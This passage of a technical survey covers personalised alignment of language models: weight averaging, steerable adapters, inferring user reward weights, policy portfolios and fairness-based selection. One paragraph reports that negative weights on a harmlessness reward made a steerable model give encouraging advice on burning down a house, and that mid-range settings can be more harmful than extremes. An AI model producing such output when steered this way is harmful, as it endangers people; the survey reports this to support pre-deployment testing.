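Researchers disagree about how much computation parameter averaging requires at inference. Li and colleagues say rewarded soups require the same amount as a single model. Gupta and colleagues say they require more, because a service whose users all want different reward weights would have to compute a new average for each query. Both are right, but about different situations. With two full 7-billion-parameter models, the service must read 14 billion numbers for each new average before it generates the first token. A provider who offers only a few settings can compute the averages once and store them.

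With adapters, the provider can also leave the base model unchanged and add each adapter's output separately, in the right proportion. LambdaMix's two adapters have about 0.15% as many parameters as the base model, so they add little arithmetic. But this figure excludes the time needed to move adapters in and out of memory and to process queries with different settings together. Karouzos and Aletras count completions and stored parameters, not elapsed time, so their results don't show how fast a busy service would run with hundreds of adapters. They note that a provider can merge the mixture for a fixed weighting into the base model before generating any text, so offering a short list of fixed settings removes the extra computation entirely.

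### Why keep a short list at all?

These results are a strong argument against training a portfolio from scratch. If one run produces a policy for any weighting, and those policies are better than separately trained ones, the provider saves nothing by limiting the number of policies. Users are also worse off with a portfolio, because it is only guaranteed to come close to what each of them wants.

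Kim and colleagues reply that a provider must still test the settings it offers. Four rewards allow 286 settings when weights vary in steps of 0.1, while their HelpSteer portfolio had only five policies. Cheaper testing could weaken this argument, but lower training costs would not affect it.

If the provider tests only the extreme settings, it can miss harmful behavior at the settings in between. The example with tokens A and B shows why. Each specialist gives the response that starts with B only 9% of the time, but the exact best policy for equal weights gives it 88% of the time. That response was a good compromise, but a harmful response that earned 0.7 from each reward model by exploiting weaknesses in both would be just as common at equal weights, and it would seldom appear in tests of the two specialists.

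Trained systems don't always change smoothly either. Karouzos and Aletras moved the weights in ten equal steps and counted how often a reward's average score fell when its weight rose. For the prompt-conditioned model on Qwen3.5-9B, this happened three times for helpfulness and twice for harmlessness. For LambdaMix, it happened once, for helpfulness. Single responses are less predictable than averages. When they asked LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing, the harmlessness scores were 10.6 with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness, so the middle setting gave the most harmful answer.

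Choosing which weights to accept is a safety decision. Shi and colleagues showed that MOD also works with negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave encouraging advice on burning down a house. A provider can easily rule out negative weights, but without further restrictions a user could still set the harmlessness weight to zero. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restricting them where necessary.

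A short list makes this manageable only if users cannot go beyond it. They then lose at most the portfolio's worst-case gap, which the provider can often bound with very little data. On the mathematics task with Qwen3.6-27B, LambdaMix's accuracy rose from 0.470 to 0.953 across the 11 settings, while compliance with the instructions fell from 0.978 to 0.745. Accuracy never fell and compliance never rose from one setting to the next, so no setting in the sweep has accuracy above 0.953 or compliance above 0.978. Suppose the provider offers only the two extreme settings, and a user puts weight t on accuracy and 1 − t on compliance. Compared with the best setting in the sweep for that user, the accurate setting loses at most 0.233(1 − t) and the compliant one at most 0.483t. The smaller of these never exceeds 0.16 for any t. If a loss of 0.16 is too much, the provider can test a third setting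 and add it.

A steerable model can therefore serve as PALM's policy oracle, as MOD did in two of Kim and colleagues' experiments, while PALM selects which settings to keep. Each oracle call then requires generating and scoring responses instead of a training run. For two rewards, a provider can score all 11 settings, so PALM's search saves little. For four rewards and a grid of 14,911 weightings, testing every weighting on 1,000 prompts would take about 15 million responses, so a search that skips most of the grid is still worthwhile.

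A short list of settings helps more when each setting takes more work to test. If automatic scoring of average rewards is enough, a provider with two or three rewards could test a fine grid and let users choose freely within it. But even 11 settings may be too many if each one needs days of work by human testers. Most of the direct comparisons above, including all of those for LambdaMix, involve only two rewards, so it is uncertain whether one model can match separately trained policies when there are many more rewards.

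## How is a user matched to a policy?

The user can state weights for the objectives, and the provider then finds the policy in its portfolio that scores highest at those weights. The provider can also infer the weights from the user's choices between pairs of responses. Or the user can try the policies and pick one, without anyone needing to know the weights.

### Stated weights

Asking for weights takes one question, but the answer can be misleading. In Kim and colleagues' example, a user picks (0.75, 0.25) and gets unexpected behaviour. This can happen with policies A and C. With a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on brevity, A scores 0.8 and C scores 0.775, so the user gets A, even though its brevity reward is only 0.2 and C's is 0.7. Someone who put a quarter of the weight on brevity may well have expected more of it.

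The weights set an exchange rate between the rewards. At (0.75, 0.25), a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.3 in brevity. A has 0.2 more helpfulness than C, which makes up for a loss of up to 0.6 in brevity. The actual loss is 0.5, so the user is matched to A. To choose weights well, the user needs to know roughly what trade-offs the policies offer and how the provider scaled the rewards. If the provider doubled all the brevity scores, the same weights would match the user to C.

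People may also be unable to describe what they want. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) compares experts' scores for business proposals with the criteria they said they used, and concludes that their judgement is partly tacit and not always easy to put into words.

### Learning the rewards and the weights together

Two methods avoid the question by learning from choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, present a similar one. Both assume that all users share a few base rewards φ₁, …, φ_J and that each user's own reward is a weighted sum of these. A user with weights w prefers response y to response y' with probability

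1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_j[φ_j(x, y) − φ_j(x, y')])).

The user's choice between two responses is modeled with the Bradley–Terry model. If the two responses have the same weighted reward, the user is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Once the base rewards are known, estimating a new user's weights is a logistic regression, which a computer can solve reliably. Learning the base rewards is harder because the weights are unknown too. Doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it, for example, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

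- Collect choices from many users about the same pairs of responses, and arrange them in a table with one row per user and one column per pair.
- Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the J patterns that best reproduce the table. This gives starting weights for each user and starting values for each pair.
- Train a neural network to reproduce those values from the text.
- Adjust the network and the weights together so that the observed choices become as likely as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

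When they replaced the second step with random starting values, results varied much more between training runs.

Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model, which represents each prompt and response as 4,096 numbers. They learn the users' weights together with a matrix that turns these numbers into base rewards. They average the error within each user first, so users who made many comparisons don't dominate the result.

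LoRe's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they fit the definition of a portfolio directly. PReF's weights can be any real numbers, and their overall size partly reflects how consistently a user chooses. A provider would have to rescale them before choosing a policy, because with a KL penalty, doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. Negative weights are a bigger problem. One base reward can represent a taste for long answers in some users and for short ones in others, so a portfolio has to cover both signs. Six base rewards have 64 combinations of signs, each of which is a separate six-reward problem.

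### Choosing the questions

Bose and colleagues use whatever comparisons a user has already made. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question to reduce the uncertainty about the user's weights. For each past question s, let φ_s be the vector of differences in base rewards between the two responses, and p_s the predicted probability that the user picks the first. The information so far is the matrix

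H = κI + Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s)φ_sφ_sᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and κ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty about a new question with differences φ is proportional to √(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

Suppose there are two base rewards and κ = 0.1. The first question compares responses that differ by 1 on the first reward and not at all on the second. After the user answers, the uncertainty is about 2.1 for another question like it and 3.2 for a question about the second reward alone, so the next question should be about the second reward. Shenfeld and colleagues find the direction with the greatest uncertainty and generate two responses that differ along it. In their test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

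The number of questions needed also depends on how many features describe the responses. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tests another method that asks users to compare responses. With 64 features, the win rate rose from 52% with no questions to 85% with about five and 96% with about 21. With 512 features, the method needed about 34 questions to reach 86%.

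### How much does personalisation help?

The next table gives Bose and colleagues' results for users who were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the model predicted the user's choice. The baseline learns one reward for all users.

| Data | New users | Comparisons per new user | Baseline accuracy | LoRe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
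| PersonalLLM, similar users | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per earlier user | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per earlier user | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe did better in every case, but its lead on the Reddit data fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the earlier users supplied more comparisons. Some of the advantage may therefore come from making better use of scarce training data rather than from adapting to individuals. Accuracy is much lower for real people than for simulated ones, whose choices are designed to follow a weighted sum.

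Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mostly on simulated users. In one dataset, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two preferences, such as formal and concise. PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. An earlier method, variational preference learning, scored 78%, 80% and 80% after the same numbers of answers. The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and a measure of how well the rewards predict choices in another. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

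PReF was also compared with preferences that people had stated in words. Participants in PRISM, a study with 1,500 people from 75 countries, had each written instructions for a language model. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF reached 76.7% with five answers and 80.2% with ten. This seems to favour inferred preferences over stated ones, but language models simulating the participants gave the answers and judged the results.

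Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small test with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses, 15 used to learn their weights and 15 to test the result. Volunteers preferred the personalised responses to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some almost always preferred the personalised response, while others were close to indifferent. Each personalised response was a revision of the GPT-4o response. The test did not include a comparison with randomly chosen revisions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from revising and how much from the learned weights.

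*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), however, cites Rezk and colleagues (2025), who found that methods without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and at producing good responses.

### Do the users differ enough?

Kang asks when choices from a group of users are enough to learn both the shared rewards and each user's weights. Suppose there are two base rewards and every user gives the second half the weight of the first. Their choices then depend only on φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, so no amount of data can separate the two rewards. Kang's user-diversity condition requires users' weights to vary enough to reveal any difference in the shared rewards that could change somebody's best response. The condition holds if the average of wwᵀ over users has full rank, meaning that the users' weight vectors point in J independent directions.

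If the condition holds, a simple learner that always acts on its latest estimates has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. If it fails, Kang proves that the total loss over T rounds grows at least as fast as log T for a broad class of learners. For learning from a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring the average loss down to ε grows only as log(1/ε). These results rest on several assumptions:

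- There is a fixed, finite set of users, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses.
- The true rewards belong to the class of models that the learner fits, and this class is compact and continuous, so parameters are bounded and small changes in them have small effects.
- For every user and prompt, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin.
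- The loss counts only the top-ranked response, not the randomness that a KL penalty leaves in a policy's answers.

The second and third assumptions alone appear to guarantee the diversity condition. If the condition failed, two models would have almost the same user weights and predictions but different best responses for some user. But in a compact and continuous class, such models would also give almost the same score to every response, so with a fixed margin they would have the same best response. The lower bound therefore seems to concern a case that the assumptions rule out. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets indeed requires only the assumptions, not the diversity condition.

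Kang tested the theory only in simulations. In the online test, which had ten users and one run per setting, losses nearly stopped after an early learning phase. Real users often find two responses about equally good, so the fixed margin is unlikely to hold for them. This affects Kang's rates more than the average loss, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses adds little loss.

The theory also doesn't cover a new user who cares about something no earlier user cared about. This may have been a problem for the PReF volunteers, because their base rewards came from simulated users who differed on only seven attributes, including length, formality and humour. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest this narrow range as one reason why some volunteers were indifferent.

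One response is to describe people in far more detail. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) define a space of psychological and behavioural preferences and infer a user's position in it from several kinds of information about that person. They also built AlignX, a dataset of over 1.3 million personalised preferences. According to *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025), AlignX has 90 dimensions, covering basic needs, values and interests, and an AI system ranked the responses. The rankings are therefore not direct evidence of what a million people chose.

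A portfolio could not cover 90 dimensions by brute force, because even if each user cared about only four, there would be about 2.6 million possible sets. A detailed profile also doesn't always improve predictions. The method in *POPI* (2025) turns information about a user into a short text description for a language model. On AlignX, it improved significantly on the base model in only two of four test sets.

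### Comparing whole policies

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, ask users to compare policies instead of single responses. They assume that the provider knows every policy's expected rewards and that the user's weights are non-negative. The user names the better of two policies if their weighted rewards differ by more than τ, and otherwise calls them indistinguishable.

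The provider first finds the best policy for each reward alone, asks the user which of these they like most, and uses that one as the benchmark. It then selects more policies, whose reward vectors point in as many independent directions as possible, and measures how much the user values each one relative to the benchmark. For each comparison, the provider mixes the policy the user prefers with a "do nothing" policy that earns zero on every reward, and adjusts the mixture until the user has no preference between it and the other policy. The final proportions give the ratio of the two policies' values, and each ratio gives one linear equation for the user's weights on the rewards.

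Suppose a user's true weights are (0.6, 0.4). The user prefers A, worth 0.68, to B, worth 0.54, so A becomes the benchmark. The provider then asks the user to compare B with a policy that uses A for half of all prompts and does nothing for the rest. The user prefers B because this mixture is worth only 0.34. If the mixture uses A for 75% of prompts, it is worth 0.51, and a user who can detect a difference of 0.03 still prefers B. B is therefore worth between 75% and 100% of A, which puts the first weight between 0.5 and 0.625. Further comparisons would narrow this range towards 0.6.

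Write d for the number of rewards and m for the number of independent directions among the policies' reward vectors. Shao and colleagues prove that on the order of d·log(d/τ) comparisons are enough to find a policy whose loss is at most on the order of

(√d + 1)^(m + 14/3) · τ^(1/3).

A variant of the method replaces the first factor, which is exponential in m, with d^(13/6), but the provider must set an extra parameter. The number of comparisons grows slowly, but accuracy also improves slowly. The bound on the loss scales with the cube root of the smallest difference the user can detect, so detecting differences 1,000 times smaller would reduce the bound only to a tenth. Shao and colleagues don't know whether the cube root can be improved.

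Kim and colleagues point out that this analysis has no KL penalty. The "do nothing" policy is also awkward for language models, because an empty response is as brief as possible and so earns zero for brevity only if the reward is defined that way.

### What does a wrong estimate cost?

With a portfolio, the provider only needs to know a user's weights well enough to choose the best policy. C is the best of the three policies whenever the first weight is between about 0.29 and 0.71. For a user at 0.6, the three comparisons above already show that the weight is in this range, so asking more questions would improve the estimate without changing the policy.

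Assigning a user to the wrong policy causes little loss when the user's true weight is near the boundary. Suppose the true weight is 0.75, but the provider estimates 0.6 and assigns C. The user gets 0.775 instead of the 0.8 that A would give, a loss of 0.025. The lines for A and C differ in slope by 0.7, so the loss is 0.7 times the distance from the true weight to the boundary at 0.714. If an estimate is off by at most 0.15 and only one boundary lies between it and the true weight, the loss is at most 0.105.

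For any number of rewards, let π be the policy that is best for the true weights w among those in the portfolio, and let π̂ be the one chosen with the estimate ŵ. By the same argument as for the transfer lemma, the extra loss is at most

Σ (w_i − ŵ_i)(R_i(π) − R_i(π̂)).

It is zero if both weightings lead to the same policy. The user's total loss is this amount plus the portfolio's gap at w.

A steerable model set to the estimated weights also tolerates small errors, because with an exact optimum and a KL penalty the loss grows only with the square of the error. But its policy changes whenever the estimate does. With a portfolio, the provider can stop asking questions once all the weights that fit the user's answers lead to the same policy. The best questions may therefore differ from PReF's, which are chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights even where it doesn't affect the choice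 of policy. Inferred weights could also help a provider choose policies for its existing users, but this requires data from many people.

### Letting the user choose

Kim and colleagues note that the data needed to infer each user's weights can be costly to collect and noisy. With only three policies, a provider can skip this inference and have the user compare the policies directly. A user with weights (0.6, 0.4) who compares C with A and then with B will choose C both times. If the answers are reliable, finding the favourite among k policies takes k − 1 comparisons.

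Showing a user what a policy is like is difficult. Shao and colleagues point out that single examples can mislead, since one policy may produce a mixture of good and bad results while another is consistently mediocre. A small random sample would often miss rare but important events, such as a car crash. They therefore represent each policy by at most d + 1 weighted examples, where d is the number of rewards. The weighted average of the examples' rewards exactly equals the policy's expected rewards. For a language model with two rewards, three weighted responses would be enough. But the match holds only for the measured rewards, so the examples may not represent a policy's tone or factual accuracy.

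Users' answers are also noisy. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, each 0.1 difference in weighted reward adds 1 to the log-odds of preferring the better response, and each response earns its policy's average rewards. A user at 0.75 then prefers A to C only 56% of the time, and it would take about 170 comparisons for the majority to favour A with 95% probability. A user who cares only about helpfulness prefers A 88% of the time, so three comparisons are enough. Under this model, errors are most likely when the two policies are nearly equal for the user, and those errors lose little reward. If the provider goes by a single comparison, the average loss from choosing the wrong one of two policies is at most 0.028 for any user weights.

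Asking a user more questions makes up for their errors only if the errors are random. A user who picks the more confident response without noticing its mistakes will keep doing so, however many questions they answer.

### Changing tasks and unmeasured wants

A single weight vector can't represent a user who wants a short answer to a quick question but a long one when planning a project. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, criticise existing personalised reward models for reducing situation-dependent preferences to a small, fixed set of principles. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that rewrites a general description of a user's preferences to suit the task. The method improved results in 33 of 39 task-model combinations, with an average gain of 3.8 points across all 39, while keeping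 only 23% of the original text. The best description depended on both the task and the model.

A provider with a portfolio of policies can switch between them from task to task without further training, but it needs to know the user's weights for each task. Estimating each task's weights separately multiplies the number of questions the user must answer, while reusing answers across tasks risks applying them where they don't fit. New users are the hardest case because they have no history. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes this as an engineering problem that well-chosen questions can reduce.

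A user may want something that none of the rewards measure. Suppose a user gives equal weight to helpfulness and brevity but also values cited sources, which add 0.3 to the value of a response. Only A cites sources, so the user values A at 0.9 and C at 0.75, and chooses A. A system that models only the two rewards will underestimate how much the user cares about brevity, and may estimate the weight on helpfulness at 0.8. Now the provider adds a policy D with rewards (0.7, 0.8) that also cites sources. The user would value D at 1.05, but the system scores D at 0.72 and A at 0.84, so it keeps recommending A. If the user tried D, they would choose it, and the provider would learn that the rewards don't cover everything the user values.

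## Should the portfolio fit all weightings or the users who exist?

A provider that roughly knows its users' weights may not need to cover weightings that nobody holds. Suppose it serves 100 users and can keep only one of the policies A, B and C. Ninety of them put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on brevity, and the other ten have the opposite weights. Losses in the table are relative to the best of the three policies at each weighting.

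| Policy | Average value | Loss for each of the 90 | Loss for each of the ten | Largest loss at any weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.856 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.408 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.782 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

A has the highest average value, but it gives each of the ten users in the brevity group 0.28, when B would give them 0.84. C isn't the best policy for any of the 100 users, but it gives each of them only 0.13 less than their best policy would. A has a higher average than C as long as the brevity group makes up less than about 23% of users.

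PALM's guarantee covers every weighting, so it doesn't depend on who the users are. If a portfolio loses at most 0.2 at every weighting, its average loss is at most 0.2 for any population, including one that changes after release. A low average loss for one population doesn't ensure a low loss for another. A's average loss for these 100 users is 0.056, but a new user who cares only about brevity would lose 0.7. If badly served users leave, the provider's later data may also understate how many people want short answers.

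In this example, the conflict disappears when the portfolio can hold two policies. A and B together give each of the 100 users their best policy. Their largest loss at any weighting, 0.15 at equal weights, is also smaller than any other pair's.

### A fixed budget of policies

Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, fit a small set of policies to a known group of users. Their method is meant for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, where regulators must approve each policy and approval can take years. The developer therefore sets a budget of k policies in advance.

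In their model, n users share one environment, but each has a separate reward function. Write V_i(π_j) for the value of policy j to user i, and a_i(j) for the probability that user i gets policy j. The aim is to choose both the policies and the assignments to maximise the total

Σ_i Σ_j a_i(j)·V_i(π_j).

Searching through all the assignments is hopeless, since there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ ways to assign 100 users to five policies. Ivanov and Ben-Porat instead alternate between two steps, much as k-means clustering alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres:

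- **Assign.** Keep the policies fixed and give each user the policy with the highest value for that user.
- **Train.** Keep the assignments fixed and train each policy on the sum of its users' rewards.

Each training episode provides training data for all users, because the same actions can be scored with every user's reward function. The network that predicts future rewards makes a separate prediction for each user, so its predictions stay useful when a user is reassigned to another policy. A second version of the algorithm uses assignment probabilities instead of assigning each user to a single policy, and adjusts them by gradient descent along with the policies.

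If users differ only in their weights on shared rewards, a policy's total value to a group is the group's size times the policy's value at the group's average weights. Training for the group therefore takes a single oracle call at that average, and assigning users takes only arithmetic. The 100 users above have an average first weight of 0.82, and A's value at 0.82 is indeed 0.856.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat prove that the alternating algorithm converges to a local maximum if each training step finds the best policy. The proof relies on two facts: neither training the policies nor reassigning users can lower the total, and the number of possible assignments is finite. It doesn't cover the version they ran, which makes only one small update to each policy before reassigning users.

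The algorithm can also stop at a poor local maximum. Suppose ten users have a first weight of 0.9, 50 have 0.5 and 40 have 0.1, and the provider starts with A and C. The ten users get A and the other 90 get C. The 90 have an average first weight of 0.32, where C is still the best policy, so nothing changes and the algorithm stops. The 40 users who want brevity lose 0.13 each, or 5.2 in total. With B and C, only the ten users at 0.9 would lose anything, for a total of 1.3. A provider can guard against this by starting from several sets of policies, but each start may require more training runs.

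### How many policies did the users need?

In one of Ivanov and Ben-Porat's experiments, a character collects resources on a 5 × 5 grid. Each of 25 users wants the resource on a different tile, and the reward is higher the sooner the character collects it. With a separate policy for each user, the best possible average is 93.6. The two algorithms scored above 90 with ten policies and above 85 with three.

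A method from earlier work on personalised healthcare did much worse. It trains one policy for everybody, groups users by how that policy performs for them, and trains a policy for each group. On the grid, the shared policy visited every tile and earned every user the same reward, so the method had no basis for grouping them, and adding policies barely helped.

The other experiments used four simulated robots and up to 1,000 users, each with a preferred speed. The new algorithms generally beat the older method, though the results were closer with one robot. But these experiments also show a weakness of maximising total reward across users. A user's reward falls to zero once the robot's speed is off by 5% of the range of preferred speeds, so a policy that holds one speed rewards only users within a band covering 10% of the range. Five such policies can cover at most about half of the range,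 and users in the rest get no reward.

With five policies for one of the robots, the probability-based version did not settle on a policy for the users who wanted the highest speeds. Ivanov and Ben-Porat suggest that no policy gave these users enough reward to provide a clear learning signal. They acknowledge that maximising total value can distribute rewards unevenly, and propose fairer objectives or a guaranteed minimum for each user as future work.

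### Covering most users well

Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, deliberately leave unusual tasks uncovered. They train a committee of at most K policies for tasks drawn at random from a distribution, with tasks playing the role of users. A committee is an (ε, 1 − δ)-cover if, with probability at least 1 − δ, some member comes within ε of the best possible value on a random task. Here δ is the share of tasks the committee may leave out, not the additive loss in the definition of a portfolio. They aim to make δ as small as possible for a given K and ε.

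In one example, a robot has five tasks that require it to move at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, give or take 1. If a developer divides all five between two policies, the task at 100 interferes with the training of whichever policy it shares. If the developer leaves that task out, one policy at 11 and another at 21 cover the other four.

This criterion depends heavily on ε. In the earlier example with 100 users, suppose the portfolio can hold only one policy. At ε = 0.1, A covers 90 users and C covers none. At ε = 0.15, C covers all 100 and A still covers 90. How much the uncovered users lose makes no difference, so at ε = 0.1 A would remain the best choice even if the ten users it doesn't cover lost everything.

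Ge and colleagues describe each task by a list of numbers. They choose K representative lists so that as many tasks as possible are within a set distance of a representative on every number. They then train K policies, one for each representative or each group of tasks. In their robot-arm experiments, training one policy took about 40 hours, while choosing the representatives took about a second.

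Choosing the representatives well can still be hard. Ge and colleagues prove that even for K = 1, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation to the largest number of tasks that one representative can cover, unless P = NP. They show that such an algorithm would also give a useful approximation to the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, a problem already known to be this hard. The proof requires long lists. For short lists, they give an algorithm with a guarantee, but its running time grows exponentially with list length.

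Reward weights suit this algorithm because each list has only d numbers. With four rewards between 0 and 1, a policy trained for weights within 0.01 of a user's on every coordinate loses at most 0.04. This follows from the same argument as the transfer lemma. Ge and colleagues use a version of it to bound the loss based on how close tasks are.

The guarantee is weak in practice, though. If the best possible set of representatives covers a share c of the tasks, the algorithm covers at least (1 − 1/e)(c − Kβ), where β shrinks as the number of sampled tasks grows. With K = 3, β = 0.05 and c = 0.95, the guaranteed coverage is only about 51%, and it takes about 8,300 sampled tasks to guarantee this with 95% confidence.

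The experimental results were much better than the guarantee. On running tasks with different target speeds, where a perfect score is 0, a committee of three policies scored −54 after brief fine-tuning on a new task. A single policy trained with VariBAD, the algorithm used to train the committee's members, scored −138. Ivanov and Ben-Porat's method scored −325, but some of that gap is probably due to the training algorithm rather than how the tasks were grouped.

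On 20 robot-arm tasks not included in training, a committee of three policies succeeded 60% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 44% for the best single-policy method. Before fine-tuning, the committee succeeded 48% of the time, compared with at most 33% for committees that used standard clustering methods. Once a committee had enough members to cover the training tasks, adding more left fewer tasks in each group, and the policies generalised less well.

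Ge and colleagues also suggest that when a committee of language models gives substantially different answers to a prompt, the provider can show several of the answers and let the user choose.

### Choosing the best few candidates

Training and selection are separate problems if the provider already has many candidate policies, or a steerable model with many settings. *Data-Driven Solution Portfolios* (Drygala, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2024) studies the selection problem in general. The goal is to choose k solutions that maximise the expected value of the best one in a random scenario. For example, a commuter might work out a few routes in advance that together suit most traffic conditions, then take whichever is fastest that day.

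For a portfolio of policies, a scenario is a random user with weights w, and the objective is

average over users of max{J_w(π₁), …, J_w(π_k)}.

A greedy algorithm starts with the candidate that has the highest average value and repeatedly adds the one that raises the objective most. Each addition helps less as the portfolio grows, a property called submodularity. By a standard theorem, the greedy portfolio therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Drygala and colleagues show that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard for general distributions.

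The greedy choice can miss the best pair. Suppose half of the users give the first objective a weight of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. C has the highest average, 0.75, so the algorithm picks it first. Adding either A or B then raises the average to 0.815. But A and B together reach 0.88, because each is excellent for half of the users. The greedy result is still 93% of the optimum, far above the guarantee. But the guarantee is weak here, since C alone reaches 85%.

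Greedy selection is quick with a few hundred settings, but not when there are too many candidates to list, such as all the routes through a city. Drygala and colleagues therefore design a faster algorithm for problems in which a solution is a set of items and each item independently has a value of 0 or 1. It reaches a constant fraction of the best possible value, but the proven fraction is below 0.3% in the simplest case. The independence assumption also doesn't suit language-model policies, because their values for a user all depend on the same weights.

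*Retriever Portfolios* (2026) applies the same objective in a setting closer to language models. It considers how to choose a few retrievers, the components that fetch documents for a model to consult, so that at least one of them works well for most queries.

A worst-case guarantee requires no data about users, but selecting for a population requires a sample of it. Suppose a provider wants the best five of 286 settings and all values lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the weights of about 5,400 users are enough to estimate the average value of every possible set of five to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. In practice fewer users may be enough, but any errors in the inferred weights add to the uncertainty.

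### When everyone shares one policy

All of these methods let different users have different policies. If a developer will release only one model, the portfolio is a list of candidates, and someone has to decide how to balance the interests of the people the model affects. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), four of whom later worked on PALM, studied portfolios for this decision in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. Their portfolios cover different ways of combining people's values instead of different reward weights.

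They combine the values x₁, …, x_N of N people with a p-mean,

M_p(x) = [(x₁^p + … + x_N^p)/N]^(1/p).

At p = 1, the p-mean is the ordinary average, or utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the lowest value, or egalitarian welfare. A lower p gives more weight to whoever is worst off. The values being averaged must all be positive and on a common scale.

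The choice between A and C for the original 100 users depends on p:

| p | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.856 | 0.782 |
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
| −1 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| −∞ | 0.280 | 0.710 |

A is better when p is above about −0.6, and C is better below that. C reaches at least 91% of the best available p-mean at every p up to 1. So if these policies are the only options, C alone is a sufficient portfolio for anyone who accepts a loss of up to 9%, whatever their view of fairness.

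The egalitarian p-mean is the lowest value any user gets, while the worst-case gap is the most any user loses relative to their best policy. Suppose one user gets 0.3, the most any policy can give them, and everyone else gets 0.9, which is also their maximum. If everyone else drops to 0.3, the egalitarian p-mean stays at 0.3, but the worst-case gap rises from 0 to 0.6.

### Covering every p

Kim and colleagues want a set of policies that includes, for every p up to 1, a policy whose p-mean is at least a fraction α of the best possible. Their algorithm starts at very low values of p and moves up, relying on the fact that a p-mean never falls as p rises.

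It starts at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), which is about −44 for 100 people and α = 0.9. There, a p-mean is at most 1/α times the lowest individual value. The best policy for p₀ therefore achieves at least α times the optimal value for every lower p, including −∞.

The algorithm then looks for a higher value b such that the current policy is good enough everywhere between p and b. It doesn't have to check every value in between. If the policy's p-mean at some a is at least α times the best possible p-mean at b, the policy is good enough from a to b, because over that interval its p-mean never drops below its value at a, and the best possible p-mean never exceeds its value at b. The algorithm narrows down b by repeatedly halving the interval, trains a policy for b, and continues until it reaches p = 1.

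The number of policies doesn't grow with the number of people. Let κ be the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. The best p-mean can rise by at most a factor of κ over the whole range, and it rises by at least 1/√α between one policy and the next, apart from the last step. So the portfolio has at most

1 + 2·ln κ / ln(1/α)

policies. For κ = 100 and α = 0.9, that is 88. Because p is a single number, this bound avoids the exponential growth of PALM's.

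The search can require many more oracle calls than the final set has policies, so Kim and colleagues also tested a simpler method that makes one call per policy. It tries p₀ and 1 first, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of the interval where the existing policies seem weakest. The table shows the fraction of the best p-mean that each portfolio reached at its worst p, and the average for portfolios trained at random values of p.

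| Problem | Policies | Main algorithm | Oracle calls, main algorithm | One call per policy | Random p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 |
| Disaster relief | 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| Health calls to mothers in India | 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| Taxi serving four routes | 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
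| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

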